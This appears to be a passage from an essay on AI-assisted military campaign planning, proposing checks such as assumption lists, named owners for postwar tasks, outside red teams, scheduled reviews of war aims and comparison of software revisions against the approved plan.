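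Pete Hegseth, now secretary of war, is also changing officers' education. On 9 November 2026 he issued 33 directives for the senior military colleges, including a cut in civilian staff (Fletcher, 2026, *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on ‘victory’*). Some of the new content could help officers think about the aftermath of war. ExecutiveGov's *Pete Hegseth Orders Professional Military Education Reforms* reports that students will study failed as well as successful operations, civil-military relations and the limits of military power, and that the department plans to set common standards of AI competence for graduates of the senior colleges. But new civilian lecturers, the people most likely to understand a foreign country's politics, will get renewable three-year contracts instead of tenure. Final war games will count heavily towards grades, so whether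 officers learn to consider the aftermath will depend partly on whether the games continue after the enemy army is defeated.

### Four checks on a machine-made plan

A plan should list every assumption it makes about the aftermath, because it can have a section on the aftermath and still be worthless, as Russia's in 2022 was. Vego cites a captured document in which Russian forces were to turn to stabilisation by the tenth day, while the special services set up an occupation administration. The plan would have passed a check for a postwar phase and an agency to run it, but its assumptions were wrong, including weak resistance and a welcome from Russian speakers in the east. By Vego's figures, Russia had at most 190,000 troops for a country of about 41 million. That is fewer than five soldiers per thousand inhabitants, while a disputed American rule of thumb for fighting an insurgency is 20.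 A question like Churchill's would have exposed how much the plan relied on a welcome, and a similar question would have done the same for the American plan for Iraq in 2003.

A useful list also lets somebody find out that an assumption is false. Three entries for Plan B in the invented campaign might look like this.

| Assumption | Who could judge it | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most police will come back to work | Exiled officials, local journalists | Fewer than half report within two weeks |
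| Somebody can sign for the old government | Diplomats, intelligence staff | No reply through any channel by day 20 |
| Neighbours will close the border to weapons | Embassies in the region | Prices in the arms markets fall |

Reviewers should focus on the assumptions that could change which plan is chosen. Suppose Plan B's chance of a settlement is 0.7 if the police return and 0.3 if they don't, while Plan A's is 0.3 either way. With W at 100, B scores higher if the police are more likely than not to return. The staff can ask people who know the police whether that is the case.

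*Every task after combat should have a named owner.* A language model asked who will run the courts may well answer "international partners", and a tired reader will accept it. The owner should be a person in an organisation that has agreed in writing to do the job and given a date when its people can start. Those dates will expose gaps. If troops take the capital on day 20 under Plan A and the civilian administrators cannot arrive until day 60, somebody else has to guard the payroll records for 40 days, probably a battalion assigned to the assault. Roosevelt settled a similar question in November 1943, ten months before American troops entered Germany, by telling the Army to take initial responsibility.

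A separate team should look for flaws in the plan for ending the war. Military staffs already use red teams, groups whose job is to find flaws in a plan, but they usually play the enemy in battle. This team should assume that the battle goes exactly as planned and then explain why there is no settlement two years later, including who refused to sign and which armed group had no reason to stop fighting. A second language model can suggest explanations, but it was probably trained on much the same text as the first and may miss the same things. The team needs people who know the country, including some of its exiles, though exiles often have their own hopes for the invasion.

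The team also needs a reviewer from outside the headquarters that wrote the plan. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the attacking fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and continued. They had a fair reason, since they had other things to test, but people running an exercise can easily set aside a red team's finding when the plan is their own.

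Leaders should review the aim on fixed dates, perhaps monthly, and also when the capital falls, the enemy makes an offer or another state enters the war. At each review, someone should write down the old aim, the new one and the reason for any change. The United States took seven months to return to its original aim after China entered the Korean War in October 1950. Scheduled reviews have a precedent at the Pentagon, where Hegseth's education order requires senior leaders to meet at least every 60 days to check on the reforms.

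Regular reviews have two drawbacks. An enemy that knows the schedule may hold out until the next date for better terms, so the dates should stay secret. Leaders may also enlarge the aim at a review held just after a victory, when confidence is highest, as after the landing at Inchon. One safeguard would be to let them reduce the aim at any review, but enlarge it only after the staff has drawn up a new list of assumptions and assigned new owners. This rule would delay some justified expansions, but in most wars a delay of a few weeks would be acceptable.

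### When a plan takes a minute

In the Air Force's second experiment, the tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds. If reviewing the aftermath of each plan takes two hours, those ten plans need 20 hours of review. The reviewers will fall behind on the first morning, and the commander will be tempted to approve plans that haven't been reviewed.

But campaign plans rarely need to be ready in a minute. American forces massed near Iran for two months before the first strike, long enough for a red team review and a meeting with the State Department. Staffs can also check what all the plans share. Leaders approve the aim, the assumptions, the reserved forces and the protected buildings once, and the software can then generate any number of plans within those limits. Specifying judgment in advance, which Goldfarb and Lindsay discuss, makes checking easier here.

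Small changes can still wear away the limits. Suppose the approved plan keeps twelve companies on guard, and every morning the software revises the plan and moves one of them to the attack. After twelve mornings no guards are left, yet a program that compares each plan with the previous day's would find only minor changes. The program has to compare every revision with the plan the leaders approved, and send the revision back to them if it differs too much.

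A more awkward problem is that a language model can also fill in the checklist. If asked for assumptions, it will list forty in a few seconds, many of them true but unimportant. Officers should therefore draft how the war should end, and name the few assumptions that worry them most, before they open the software, because a staff tends to anchor on a machine's draft. This takes an afternoon, and a hurried headquarters would probably drop this check first.

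Approval should also lapse when the model changes, which may happen several times during one war. The staff's tests of the old version are weak evidence of what the new one leaves out.

The checks cannot make a leader choose. Netanyahu's reasons for putting off a decision on who would govern Gaza had nothing to do with the quality of his staff's plans. If the planning software had not run with the field blank, his officers would have faced the question every morning, and one of them would probably soon have typed in a placeholder.
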